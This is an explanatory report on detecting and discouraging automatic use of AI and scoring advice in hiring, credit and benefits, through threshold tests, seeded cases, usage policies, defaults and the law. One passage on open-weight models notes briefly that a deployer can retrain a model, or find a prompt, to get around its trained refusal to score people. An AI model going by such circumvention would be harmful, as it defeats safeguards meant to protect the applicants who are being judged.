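Suppose a benefits office uses a hosted fraud score from 0 to 100, and the developer groups the office's decisions into narrow score bands of 200 claims each.

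| Score | Claims refused |
|---|---|
| 74–75 | 15% |
| 76–77 | 16% |
| 78–79 | 18% |
| 80–81 | 94% |
| 82–83 | 95% |

The refusal rate rises by one or two percentage points from one band to the next, except at 80, where it jumps by 76 points. With 200 claims on each side, the margin of error is about 6 points, so chance can't explain the jump.

The clear change at a score of 80 might occur because the office investigates claims more closely from that score and finds more fraud, rather than because it refuses them automatically. Closer checks by lenders similarly help explain the jump at a credit score of 620. If the office is investigating more closely, the logs should record staff spending much longer on claims scoring 80 or above.

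Decisions may also match the score because of another rule. For example, the law may require the office to refuse claims without proof of identity, and the model may give all such claims a score of at least 80. The developer can exclude those claims and repeat the test.

Staff may instead be choosing answers to get the score they want, as some Polish counsellors could. If officials decide to refuse a claim and then choose answers that bring it to 80, the score only records their decision. An unusual number of claims just above 80, with few just below, would be a sign of this.

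The display could also be the cause. If the score turns red at 80, reviewers may open every file and still refuse nearly all the red ones. This is hardly better for claimants, but the developer could fix it by changing the display, whereas only the office can drop its own rule.

In the Kentucky bail study mentioned earlier, two things changed at the same cut-off. From June 2011, defendants at the top of the moderate-risk range received a lenient recommendation, while those with slightly higher scores did not. But the label also changed there, from moderate to high risk. The study therefore compared the jump at that score before and after the recommendations began. A developer can make a similar comparison when a deployer changes its settings. If the office moves its threshold from 80 to 85 and the jump moves too, most other explanations become implausible.

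The test can also miss an automatic cut-off when it combines decisions made with different cut-offs. Suppose ten offices of equal size refuse claims automatically, each with a different cut-off score from 71 to 80. If each office's refusal rate jumps by 76 percentage points at its cut-off, the combined rate rises by about 7.6 percentage points at each score, as if officials were gradually becoming stricter as scores rose. A recruiter who reads only the 300 highest-scoring applications for each vacancy also has a different cut-off each time. The developer therefore has to test each office, and sometimes each batch, separately.

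A developer that tests every score from 1 to 99 can also find a threshold that isn't there. At the usual 5% significance level, about five scores will appear to have a jump by chance, so the developer should check any modest jump against the next month's decisions.

### Planting known errors

These signals don't directly measure whether reviewers catch mistakes, because the developer seldom knows which recommendations were wrong. To test this, the developer and the deployer can mix *seeded cases*, which contain known errors, into the ordinary queue.

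Suppose a developer adds 60 old, honest claims to 6,000 live ones over a month, each with a false recommendation to refuse, and reviewers catch 6. The catch rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 20%. Even at 20%, reviewers would miss four out of five errors, so the result is enough to show that the review is weak. The interval is too wide to rank two offices with similar results, and halving its width would take about 240 test cases.

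The catch rate means little without the override rate on ordinary cases. If reviewers override 10% of those as well, they may be disagreeing more or less at random. If they override only 1%, they are noticing something about the planted errors, but far too rarely. The test should also include old cases with correct recommendations, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch all 60 errors. Gaube and colleagues similarly distinguish detecting errors from the harder goal of also trusting the system when it is right.

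The result also depends on which errors the developer plants. A payslip in the wrong name is easier to spot than a misread date. The fairest choice is probably a sample of mistakes the model has made. Some should go in cases the software does not flag, because a reviewer who never opens those cases will miss every error in them.

Nobody should attach a false recommendation to a live claim. If reviewers caught 10% of the false recommendations, 54 of the 60 honest claimants would lose their benefits because of the test. Closed cases are safer, provided the office may lawfully reuse them and changes the personal details. The software can give each one a mark hidden from reviewers and block any letter, payment or change of record for marked cases. The team should check that this block works before any reviewer receives a test case. It must also keep the test cases out of the office's statistics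 and the next model's training data.

Reviewers may feel tricked by test cases, and managers may be tempted to punish those who miss errors when the real problem is lack of time. Telling staff that some cases are tests, without revealing which, is more honest. It will probably also make them more careful, so the catch rate may look better than it normally is. The tests take a little time away from real claimants too, since 60 cases at five minutes each use five hours. Showing reviewers the right answer after each test case would partly make up for the lost time by giving them feedback.

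### What API traffic suggests

An API developer usually doesn't see outcomes or records of reviewers' clicks, so it has to guess from the requests whether its advice is being applied automatically. The requests are consistent with an automatic filter if a customer sends the same prompt thousands of times with a different person's details, accepts only "Yes" or "No", and keeps up steady traffic through the night.

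A pattern of use that suggests automatic decisions can also come from a university labelling old records for research, or a deployer rerunning past cases to test a new version. A recruiter who reads every file might use the "Yes" answers only to choose which to read first. An automatic gate can also look like advisory use, because a customer can ask for a balanced page about each applicant and write code that extracts a single number from it.

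Suppose 1% of a developer's 100,000 customers apply its model's advice automatically. A traffic pattern that suggests this appears for 80% of them, but also for 10% of everyone else. The developer would flag 10,700 customers, of whom only 800, or about 7%, apply the advice automatically. Suspending all 10,700 would be an automatic decision based on a weak signal. The developer would do better to ask them what happens after the model answers.

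### What Anthropic publishes about automated use

Anthropic regularly analyses how people use its Claude models, using a system that summarises large samples of conversations without revealing individual ones. A classifier sorts each conversation into one of five types. Two of these count as automation because the user hands over a task with little further input, such as "Translate this document".

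In September 2025, Anthropic reported that 77% of business uses through its API followed automated patterns, compared with about 50% on Claude.ai, its chat product. That November, API traffic was still mostly automated, but the automated share on Claude.ai had fallen to 45% (Anthropic, 2026). By February 2026, the automated share of API traffic had also dropped sharply, although API workflows were still far more likely than chats to consist of plain instructions (Anthropic, 2026).

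The drop may have little to do with human review. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had grown to a large share of API traffic by then. It splits a job into many small requests, which could affect how the classifier labels them.

These figures don't measure how often a model's answer settles a case. A translation counts as automation even if a translator then checks every line. If a recruiter discusses each applicant with Claude at length and always follows its verdict, those chats would probably count as augmentation, Anthropic's term for collaborative use. The amount of back-and-forth also depends on the product. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) found that the median chat that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of conversation, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt. The writer may have edited the text just as carefully in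 both cases.

The analysis is more useful for identifying which uses to investigate. Between November and February, sales and outreach work at least doubled its share of API traffic. That work includes researching which potential customers are worth pursuing, a form of triage. Anthropic could ask companies doing this research whether a salesperson ever looks at the rejected names.

Anthropic already asks customers about their work in general. For its *Working with AI* (2026), researchers interviewed people at 58 companies that use Claude. An interviewer can ask who reads an output and what happens if they disagree with it, which a developer can't learn from traffic alone. But honest answers may still be wrong, as the ICO found with employers who mistakenly believed they had meaningful human involvement.

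### Detection without reading the files

Customers have good reasons not to let a developer inspect their cases. The prompts may contain medical records or job applications, and the people in those files never agreed to let a software company study them. Heavy monitoring can also drive customers to run a model on their own machines, where the developer can't monitor its use at all.

On the other hand, people rejected by a hidden automatic threshold have a strong interest in its discovery and no say in the contract between developer and deployer.

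The developer can avoid much of this conflict by asking for counts instead of files. The discontinuity test needs only a table with the number of cases and refusals in each score band, to which the deployer could add the number of unopened files and the median review time. The table contains no names, and the deployer can leave out bands with so few cases that someone might recognise a person.

This also works for software that runs on the deployer's machines. The developer can supply a small program that produces the table there, and the deployer can check the table before sending it. Unless the contract permits an audit, the developer has to trust the figures. An honest deployer may want the table too, because it may have a gate without knowing it, as the supermarket did in its second year.

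## How can a developer discourage or prevent automatic use of its advice?

If a developer suspects that a deployer is using its advice to decide cases automatically, the developer can ask the deployer to stop, make automatic use harder, or withhold the output that makes it possible. Asking is easy but rarely seems to be enough. The more forceful measures mostly work only while the developer runs the product, and they may drive customers away.

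### Disclaimers and usage policies

A disclaimer like the one for Talenteria's hiring tool does not change any of the tool's settings. In 1997, Fannie Mae stated that it had no minimum credit score, but many lenders applied one anyway.

Documentation of the intended use helps more if it describes the review the developer had in mind. A supermarket can't learn from the phrase "for decision support only" what a cut-off of 60 would do. The developer could explain that it tested the score with recruiters who read every file, and that a cut-off of 60 would have excluded, say, 30 of every 100 people they invited to interview. A manager might still set the cut-off, but she would know roughly how many applicants it might exclude whom recruiters would have interviewed.

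Companies that supply general-purpose language models can't document every use, so they publish rules about types of use. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". The areas include employment, housing, credit, insurance, medicine and migration. An earlier version used the word "decisions" instead of "actions". The current term covers decisions, transactions, submissions and "other steps" that materially affect a person, which makes it harder to argue that an early filter doesn't count because the real decision comes later. But the policy doesn't define human review, so a manager who glances at each rejection might claim to comply.

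Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, whose current version took effect on 12 November 2026, is more specific. In eleven high-risk areas, someone with the training or experience to evaluate the model's recommendation must "meaningfully review" it before anyone acts on it, and must have the authority to change it. The people affected must also be told that AI was involved. For employment, the rule covers screening and ranking candidates as well as rejecting them, so the supermarket's second-year filter would break it.

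This was less clear under the previous update, in which Anthropic said the high-risk requirements applied only to consumer-facing outputs. An employer could have argued that a ranking seen only by its recruiters was not consumer-facing. According to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), most of the latest changes clarify existing rules. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claudes neue Usage Policy*, points out that explicit wording still matters because a company's customers and its own lawyers can now hold it to the text.

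The review requirement does not apply when the model carries out a fixed rule without assessing the individual, such as rejecting applicants who lack a required licence. This exemption presumably doesn't cover rejecting everyone the model scores below 60, even though the cutoff is fixed, because the score is itself an assessment of the applicant.

Both companies monitor use and can cut off customers who break the rules, and OpenAI lets customers appeal. Until November 2022, OpenAI also required developers to register their applications. It then switched to a mix of automated and manual monitoring, which is less work for both developers and OpenAI but gives OpenAI less information about what each application is for.

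Little is known about how well the two companies enforce the human-review rules. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 0.002% of 250,000 analyzed conversations broke the company's election rules. Neither company appears to publish a similar figure for missing human review. That figure would be much harder to produce because a recruiter's failure to open a file, unlike a request for a fake message from a political candidate, isn't visible in the conversation.

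A contract can help by giving the developer a right to ask how customers use its service. Anthropic's terms for schools require customers to cooperate with reasonable requests for this information, but leave it to them to judge where human review is appropriate.

### Defaults

Many deployers never change a product's default settings, so those defaults can matter more than the documentation. In 2018, for example, Amazon's face recognition service, Rekognition, returned matches with a similarity score of at least 80% unless the customer chose another threshold, although Amazon recommended 99% for police work.

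That July, the American Civil Liberties Union compared photographs of members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs at the default setting. The software wrongly matched 28 members. Amazon replied that the 80% setting suited everyday uses such as recognising objects, and that it had found no false matches in its own test at 99%.

Amazon's recommendation of a 99% threshold worked only if each police force read it and changed the default. In 2019 a sheriff's office in Oregon, an early customer, told the news site Gizmodo that it did not use a threshold. Amazon suspended police use of its face recognition for a year in June 2020 and extended the suspension indefinitely in 2021. Setting the default to 99% for police accounts would have been a much smaller step than a suspension.

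Such a default would have helped police forces that hadn't thought about the threshold, but not those that wanted more matches. The British police chiefs who reversed their higher threshold understood the effect of lowering it.

A hiring tool could come with no default cut-off and show every application. If an employer wanted a cut-off, it could first have to enter how many good applicants it would be willing to lose to avoid one wasted interview, and the software could calculate the threshold from that number. The employer could still set the threshold to 60 instead, but someone would have had to consider that trade-off first.

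### Changing what the reviewer sees

A developer can also withhold the exact score and give only a category. *Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) tested this with 149 US loan specialists averaging 12 years' experience. Each specialist decided whether to approve 50 real past applications, ten under each of five conditions, and earned ten cents per correct decision.

In three of the conditions, specialists saw only whether the model's estimated chance of repayment was above a cut-off. Dreyfuss and Hoong derived the theoretically best cut-off, which is roughly the score at which someone with no other information would start approving loans. This cut-off was 50% because both kinds of mistake cost the specialists the same, and the cost rule would also suggest 50%. The other two conditions used cut-offs of 30% and 70% for comparison.

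| What specialists saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 68% |
| The full score | 70% |
| Whether the score was above 30 | 69% |
| Whether the score was above 50 | 74% |
| Whether the score was above 70 | 67% |

The specialists did best with the derived cut-off, four percentage points better than with the full score, or about three after adjusting for differences between applications. They also took about three seconds less per application. Neither the full score nor the other two cut-offs helped them significantly compared with no AI.

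The yes-or-no answer helped even though it contains less information than a score. A specialist with doubts about an applicant might approve the loan if the score is 90 but refuse it if the score is 60. If she learns only that the score is above 50, she can't tell these cases apart and is more likely to approve both. In this experiment that was an improvement, because the model had all the information she had and her doubts added nothing to its prediction.

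The gain therefore came from making people follow the model more closely, the opposite of what a developer trying to protect independent judgment wants. A child-welfare worker who has just spoken to the caller does know something the model doesn't, and a coarser signal could lead her to disregard that knowledge. A yes-or-no answer is also the kind of input an automatic filter needs.

Withholding the score stops deployers from choosing a bad cut-off. When Dreyfuss and Hoong asked the specialists which cut-off they would like, many picked one above 50, although a cut-off of 70 had given them no benefit. At the end of the study, 69 specialists chose to see the full score, 45 preferred a yes-or-no signal and 35 wanted no AI. A developer that removes the score will therefore annoy some users.

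The developer can take the milder step of showing a range instead of a single score. A range of "45 to 65" shows the recruiter that a score of 55 is uncertain, but a filter can still use the midpoint. If the software gives no score to applicants near the cut-off, the deployer has to decide how to handle them. This helps only if the deployer doesn't reject them for having no score. The recruiter's spreadsheet had a similar problem, because it hid every answer beginning "It depends".

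### Making the reviewer think first

Other designs try to make the reviewer think before she can accept the advice. She may have to record her own view first, wait a while for the advice, or click to request it.

In an online experiment with 199 people, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that such steps made participants less likely to follow wrong advice than ordinary explanations did. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this overreliance the most. The steps also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who don't.

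In the loan experiment, however, stating a judgment before seeing the model's signal made no systematic difference to the final decision. In the face-matching study described earlier, it did not make people significantly more accurate overall. Judging first therefore seems worth trying mainly where reviewers have information of their own.

These forcing steps also take time. An extra 30 seconds on each of 400 cases a day adds up to 200 minutes, and if the deployer doesn't hire anyone to cover this, reviews will be quicker and poorer. The same 200 minutes would be enough to read 20 cases carefully, at ten minutes each. Forcing steps also can't help applicants whose files the reviewer never opens.

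### Limiting what the deployer can configure

A developer that hosts the product can block the software from completing certain actions. The most useful limit is probably to allow automatic approvals but not automatic refusals. Anthropic's policy is similar. Where the law allows, a deployer may act without human review to pay an insurance claim, approve care that a clinician has ordered, or grant a public benefit or a healthcare service. A reduced amount or an approval with conditions still needs a reviewer.

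The exemption doesn't cover jobs, loans or housing. This makes sense for jobs, where advancing one applicant usually means passing over another, so automatic approvals can amount to automatic refusals.

Software that can only approve cases can still refuse people in practice if it sends the remaining cases to a queue that nobody reads, as could happen with mortgage referrals. The developer therefore also has to decide what happens to an unread case.

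In the earlier example, the benefits office's reviewer opened only a fifth of the flagged claims, and the office refused the rest unread. If the office paid the unread claims instead, the outcome would change for four-fifths of the flagged claims.

| What happens to unread flags | Honest claims refused | Frauds paid | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 817 | 108 | 18,770 |
| Paid | 57 | 428 | 9,970 |

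The reviewer does the same work in both cases, but changing the default nearly halves the cost. Even so, the cost is only slightly lower than the 10,000 it would take to pay every claim unchecked. It could be higher if people learned that the office pays most flagged claims and more of them submitted false ones. The change protects honest claimants, but the office still has too few reviewers.

A developer can also keep a cut-off inactive until the deployer has tested it on its own past cases. Strong but indirect evidence for this comes from the Epic sepsis study, in which hospitals needed very different thresholds to catch the same share of cases. A new deployer that lacks enough past cases with known outcomes could use the score without a cut-off until it has them.

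Logging each change to a threshold takes less work. The software can record who made the change, when and why, and, before it takes effect, show how many of last month's cases it would have affected. A log doesn't stop anyone from setting a bad threshold, but it would make a gate like the supermarket's, which nobody consciously chose, less likely, because each change is recorded under someone's name.

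Finally, the software can pick a small random share of cases and hide the score until a reviewer has read the whole file and recorded a decision. The choice should be random because reviewers have preferences about which cases to check. In workshops on checking AI grading, Faas and colleagues found that participants liked the approach of focusing on answers that were easy and enjoyable to grade. Random review also brings in some applicants the model would have excluded, whose outcomes the deployer would otherwise never see.

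A deployer that can export the scores can get around all of these limits by applying any rule it likes in a spreadsheet. Hospital staff have found ways around much stricter blocks. A developer that wants these limits to hold has to restrict exports as well, which will inconvenience customers who want the data for legitimate reasons such as audits.

### Withholding the score altogether

A developer can avoid the export problem by not producing the score. The tenant-screening company SafeRent had to stop scoring one group of applicants after a lawsuit.

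SafeRent gave rental applicants a score from 200 to 800. Landlords set a threshold, and SafeRent used it to recommend whether to accept or decline each applicant. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions, LLC*, the score relied heavily on credit history and eviction records but ignored housing vouchers, through which a public agency pays most of the rent. Two Black women with vouchers sued in 2022, alleging that the score discriminated against Black, Hispanic and low-income applicants.

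Fortune (2024) reports that SafeRent's service let landlords decide whether to accept a tenant. The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *Order Certifying Class for Settlement Purposes* (2024) refers to "decline" recommendations that SafeRent made in some cases from its score and the landlord's threshold. These recommendations left the landlord little to decide, and a landlord who followed them all would have had an automatic cut-off without writing any code.

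The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts approved a settlement of about $2.3 million on 20 November 2024. Its *Final Approval Order* (2024) states that the settlement is not an admission of liability. For at least five years, SafeRent may not give landlords a score or an accept-or-decline recommendation for applicants with vouchers unless outside experts first validate the model for fairness. It may still supply background information, and it must teach its customers about the limits of its scores.

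A landlord can still reject a voucher holder after a quick look at her record, but he has to look at something other than a score. The protection covers only people with vouchers, so landlords can keep applying a cut-off to everyone else. It also depends partly on landlords' honesty, because a customer that requests a score must certify that the applicant has no voucher, according to Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent’s $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024). The terms don't show whether more voucher holders have found homes as a result, which would be the best evidence that withholding the score works.

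### When customers can download the weights

Most of these measures become ineffective once anyone can download a model's weights. The developer can put the same usage rules in a licence, but it can no longer see requests or suspend accounts. It can still recommend a threshold in its documentation and sample code, which has some value because many deployers will probably copy it.

The developer can also train the model to give reasons before a verdict, or to decline to score people. This training works until a deployer retrains the model or finds a prompt that gets around it. The developer cannot hide the model's numerical score, because anyone who runs the model can read the probability of each possible next word. The deployer now writes the surrounding software, and so decides whether to include waiting periods, approve-only locks and threshold logs.

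However, many employers and hospitals that use an open model will buy a finished product built around it rather than run the model themselves. The company selling that product is the developer of the scoring system and can still use every measure described here. The model's original developer can help by publishing test results and a ready-made review screen, so that careful use is easy.

### Could stricter rules backfire?

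A customer that dislikes a restriction may move to a less careful supplier. The applicants are then no better off, and the first developer loses whatever influence it had. This is a good reason to begin with measures that inconvenience customers little, such as better defaults and threshold logs, which are much less likely to drive them away than compulsory waiting times or a ban on exports.

It is a weaker argument against having any rules at all, because some customers may value a supplier that helps them avoid lawsuits and bad publicity. Customers also gain less by switching between two large suppliers with similar rules, as OpenAI and Anthropic now have.

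A more serious problem is that reviewers learn to complete any extra step without thinking. When required to explain each decision, they soon paste "agree with score" into hundreds of cases. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated the review of AI agents' actions and found that sending every action to a reviewer who tires let more dangerous ones through than sending about two thirds of them. This result follows from how the simulation models fatigue, not from a study of people. A developer should therefore add steps only where a reviewer is likely to contribute something, such as refusals near the cut-off, and check afterwards whether decisions changed.

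### The case for open automation

Some deployers would treat people better if they automated openly. When a reviewer adds no information and little care, her signature mainly makes the decision look more considered than it was. In the loan experiment, the model alone would have been right 82% of the time, eight percentage points higher than the specialists at their best. The test favored the model, though, because Dreyfuss and Hoong included only people who had originally received loans. The figure therefore doesn't show how well the model would judge those the lender had turned away.

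A deployer that admits its decisions are automated can tell people about the cut-off, test it on local outcomes, and let them appeal to someone who has time to read the file. Whether this protects people better than a token review depends largely on how many of them appeal.

With no reviewer, the benefits office would wrongly refuse 950 honest claims, 133 more than with its overstretched reviewer. If 90% of honest claimants' appeals succeed, open automation would leave fewer of them wrongly refused than the reviewer does, provided more than about 16% of the 950 appeal. If half appealed, about 430 would get their money.

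If only 0.2% appealed, as the plaintiffs in the UnitedHealth case say happened there, the office would correct about two of its 950 mistakes. So a formal right to appeal does very little if hardly anyone uses it. The refusal letter has to say that software made the decision and give the reasons for it, and appealing should take one click or a phone call. If a mistake could leave someone without food or medicine, payments should continue until a person has decided the appeal.

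The two companies' policies leave little room for this. Even where the law lets an employer reject low scorers automatically, as in Britain, OpenAI and Anthropic still require human review if their models produce the scores. The employer must then hire more reviewers, change supplier or take the cheapest option, which is to pretend to comply.

A developer could instead allow automatic refusals by deployers that disclose their cut-off, show local test results and pay for a working appeals process. OpenAI already grants some partners exceptions to its rules case by case, after considering the proposed use and its safeguards. Extending this to ordinary employers would take staff and money, but it would give employers a reason to be honest about which decisions they automate.

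## When does the law treat a score as the decision?

How the law distinguishes advice from a decision determines whether a deployer has to admit that it refuses people automatically. Some rules base the distinction on the kind of system the deployer uses, and others on how strongly the score influences the outcome or how well a person reviews the score.

To compare the rules, this section uses a hypothetical bank that buys credit scores from an agency. The bank receives 1,000 loan applications, 200 of which score below its cut-off. A loan officer spends about 20 seconds on each of those 200 applications and refuses 196. The bank's contract with the agency requires it to consider factors besides the score.

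### The SCHUFA ruling

SCHUFA is a German company that predicts how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender turned down a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some that she believed was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions.

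The data protection authority in the state of Hesse rejected her complaint in 2020. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) whether Article 22 of the GDPR applies to the score itself. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU ruled that it does if the lender "draws strongly" on the score.

The court considered Article 22's three conditions separately. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automatic. For the third condition, a legal or similarly significant effect, it relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The court concluded that producing a score is already a decision if the score plays "a determining role" in granting credit.

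When the law treats the score as the decision, the agency rather than the bank is the one deciding. This weakens the argument that a person signs off on every refusal. The loan officer works on the bank's refusal but has no part in the agency's calculation, which is fully automatic however long she spends on the file.

The court was worried about a gap in protection. If the score counted only as preparation for the bank's decision, SCHUFA would not have made an automated decision, so OQ could not demand an explanation of one from SCHUFA. The bank's refusal might count as an automated decision, which would entitle OQ to an explanation from the bank, but a bank generally doesn't know how the agency calculated the score and so couldn't explain it.

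Article 22 prohibits the decisions it covers unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. The prohibition applies even if the person doesn't object. Even under these exceptions, there must be safeguards, including the right to have a person step in and to contest the result. Germany had a law on using credit scores, but the Wiesbaden court doubted that it covered creating them, and the CJEU left that court to decide whether the law was a valid exception.

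### How strongly is "strongly"?

The invented bank refuses 98% of low scorers, which seems to be what the court meant by "almost all cases", although the judgment gives no percentage. Suppose a second bank buys the same scores, gives at least as much weight to income and savings as to the score, and refuses 90 of its 200 low scorers (45%). The score is probably not a decision for that bank's applicants.

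So the agency's legal duties depend on how its customers use its scores. In *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), Nathan Genicot welcomes the ruling but thinks this will make it difficult to apply. The GDPR requires the agency to tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data, when it may not yet know how a buyer will use the score. The buyer may not be a lender, since landlords, employers and insurers often use credit scores too.

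The lawyers Boardman and Lölfing read the judgment narrowly in *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*. They think it does not cover a score that is only one factor among several, and that applying it to AI tools in general overstates its reach. They also question the ruling's factual premise because, in their experience, credit agencies typically tell lenders in their contracts not to rely on the score alone.

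The contract is weak evidence, though, as lenders' response to Fannie Mae's guidance showed. The CJEU relied on a finding about how banks behaved, so a contract clause should help an agency only if the banks follow it. The agency could check by asking each bank how many applicants it refused in each score band.

A high refusal rate doesn't prove that the score influenced the decisions either. A third bank might have its loan officers read every file for half an hour without seeing the score, and still refuse 190 of the 200 because those applicants' finances are poor. A jump in refusals at the cut-off would be better evidence that a bank draws strongly on the score.

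Genicot suggests treating every credit score as a decision, whatever the buyer does with it. He points to the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires agencies to tell people their scores and the main factors that lowered them. Under his approach, an agency wouldn't have to guess how much the buyer will rely on the score. But the American rule only requires disclosure, whereas Article 22 prohibits the decision unless an exception applies, which is a heavy restriction on a score that a lender barely considers.

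EDPS recommends that deployers presume a system is automated if their staff rely heavily on it. This presumption would settle many doubtful cases, but EDPS offers it as advice on good practice and states that it is not interpreting the law.

### What the agency has to explain

A second case established what people can find out once a score counts as an automated decision. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet Austria had automatically assessed the customer's credit standing and found it insufficient. An Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had not given the customer meaningful information about the logic involved. The court responsible for enforcing that ruling then asked the CJEU what the company had to do in practice.

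According to CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the February 2025 judgment, the company must describe the procedure it applied so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because few people could understand it. It may be appropriate to say how much the result would have changed with different data. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to the regulator or court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's. National law can't deny access in every case that involves a trade secret. SCHUFA's answer to OQ would probably not meet this standard.

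When a lender sets the threshold, neither the lender nor the credit agency may be able to fully explain the decision alone. Suppose the agency works out that paying off one credit card would have raised an applicant's score from 580 to 610. That would have been enough at a bank with a cut-off of 600, but not at one with a cut-off of 620. The agency may not know the cut-off, and the bank doesn't know how the card affected the score, so the applicant needs information from both.

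### The proposed rewrite of Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 in its Digital Omnibus package. *Beyond Simplification* (2026), a critical paper from EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, describes two changes. Article 22 now prohibits automated decisions, with exceptions, but would instead permit them under certain conditions. An automated decision could also count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

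The change to "necessary" would matter more to the bank. A loan officer can decide on a loan, so on a strict reading automating the decision isn't necessary. The proposal would remove that objection, although applicants could still ask for a person to step in. EDRi fears that automated decisions would become the default in credit and employment, with human intervention reduced to a formality.

It is less certain that the agency could use the same exception, because it has no contract with the applicant. Article 22 refers to a contract with "a data controller", so one could argue that the bank's contract is enough. Boardman and Lölfing think an argument from contractual necessity is possible even under the current text.

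National governments have resisted part of the proposal. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise text from the Council, which represents those governments, appeared to drop the changes to Article 22's structure. A later draft from June, in the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), appears to keep the present right not to be subject to an automated decision but to accept the looser meaning of "necessary".

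White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the governments agreed on their position in October. According to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), Parliament should settle its own in February 2027, and the two sides can negotiate only after that. Until a new law passes, the existing Article 22 applies. Even the Commission's version keeps the phrase "based solely on automated processing", so the SCHUFA test would probably survive.

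### The UK asks about the review

The UK replaced its version of Article 22 in February 2026. Under the new Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling.

The ICO looks for a reviewer who has the authority to change a decision and who really considers whether the system's output is appropriate. The loan officer has the authority, but 20 seconds is hardly enough time to consider an application. Most of the 196 refusals are therefore probably solely automated, much like the rejections of red-rated job candidates in the ICO's hiring example.

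The four low scorers she approved may be different, because she must have found something in their files that persuaded her. The result of the UK test can therefore differ for two people in the same pile. The SCHUFA test depends on the lender's pattern of using scores, so nobody can apply it to a single file.

A manager's choice of the bank's cut-off doesn't count as human involvement in the decision. The ICO takes the same view of the work people do to help design and configure hiring tools. An appeal doesn't count either if it comes after the refusal has taken effect, though the law requires a right to appeal as a safeguard.

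Admitting that its decisions are automated would restrict the bank less in Britain than in the EU. Article 22A and the provisions that follow it generally allow solely automated decisions, provided the bank tells applicants about them, lets them respond and contest the result, and offers human intervention. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data such as health records.

British courts don't have to follow the SCHUFA ruling, and it is unclear whether they would treat an agency's score as itself a decision. When the ICO published its hiring findings in March 2026, its detailed guidance on the new provisions was still a draft open for consultation. The ICO also said it expects developers of recruitment tools to review how they design and market their products, which may mean giving customers new advice on human involvement.

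### The EU AI Act goes by the type of system

The EU's AI Act treats some uses of AI as high-risk, including assessing people's creditworthiness, screening job applicants and deciding who receives public benefits. A system with one of these uses is not considered high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by "not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". This exemption covers systems that perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already finished, check past decisions for unusual patterns, or do preparatory work for an assessment.

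The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, and a credit score is a profile, so the agency can't claim it by arguing, much as SCHUFA did, that its score merely prepares the loan officer's assessment. The score is high-risk whether a bank refuses 98% of low scorers or 45%, so the agency doesn't need to know the bank's refusal rate. The exemption is still useful for software that doesn't evaluate anyone, such as a program that checks whether an application form is complete. Developers judge for themselves whether their systems qualify, and must document their reasons.

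The Act requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias and disregard or reverse an output. Deployers must assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority. A warning on the screen and a working override button would meet much of the design requirement. But awareness doesn't prevent the bias, as the trial of AI-trained physicians in Pakistan showed.

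Under another rule, a deployer takes on the developer's duties if it puts a system that wasn't high-risk to a new use that makes it high-risk. The recruiter who asks a general chatbot to score job applicants could make her employer the legal provider of a high-risk hiring system, with duties to manage its risks, test it and document it. The chatbot's developer would normally have to help with information and technical access, but a disclaimer would, unusually, remove that duty if it clearly stated that nobody may turn the product into a high-risk system.

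The rule doesn't apply to the bank, because a credit score is already high-risk before the bank turns it from advice into a cut-off. The bank may instead breach its duty to follow the developer's instructions for use, depending on how they are worded. "A loan officer must read the full application before any refusal" leaves the bank far less room to argue that it complied than "for decision support only" does.

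None of these duties applies to credit scores yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU amended the law to postpone them. *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (EUbusiness, 2026) reports that the Council gave final approval to the amendments on 29 June, and Digital Policy Alert lists them as in force since 27 July. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for credit scoring, hiring and the other listed uses, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

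### Three American tests

California's privacy regulator has written rules for technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" humans in making significant decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and loans. The rules do not apply if a person who knows how to interpret the output analyses it together with any other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. By 1 January 2027, businesses that already use such technology must give people notice and, in many cases, a way to opt out or appeal to a human.

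An earlier draft also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, for example by supplying a key factor in it. The regulator dropped this wording, which was close to the SCHUFA test. The final version is closer to Article 22A, and the loan officer would probably fail its test because she analyses so little. But much of lenders' data on loan applicants is exempt because a federal financial privacy law already covers it, so the rules will matter more to employers and landlords than to banks.

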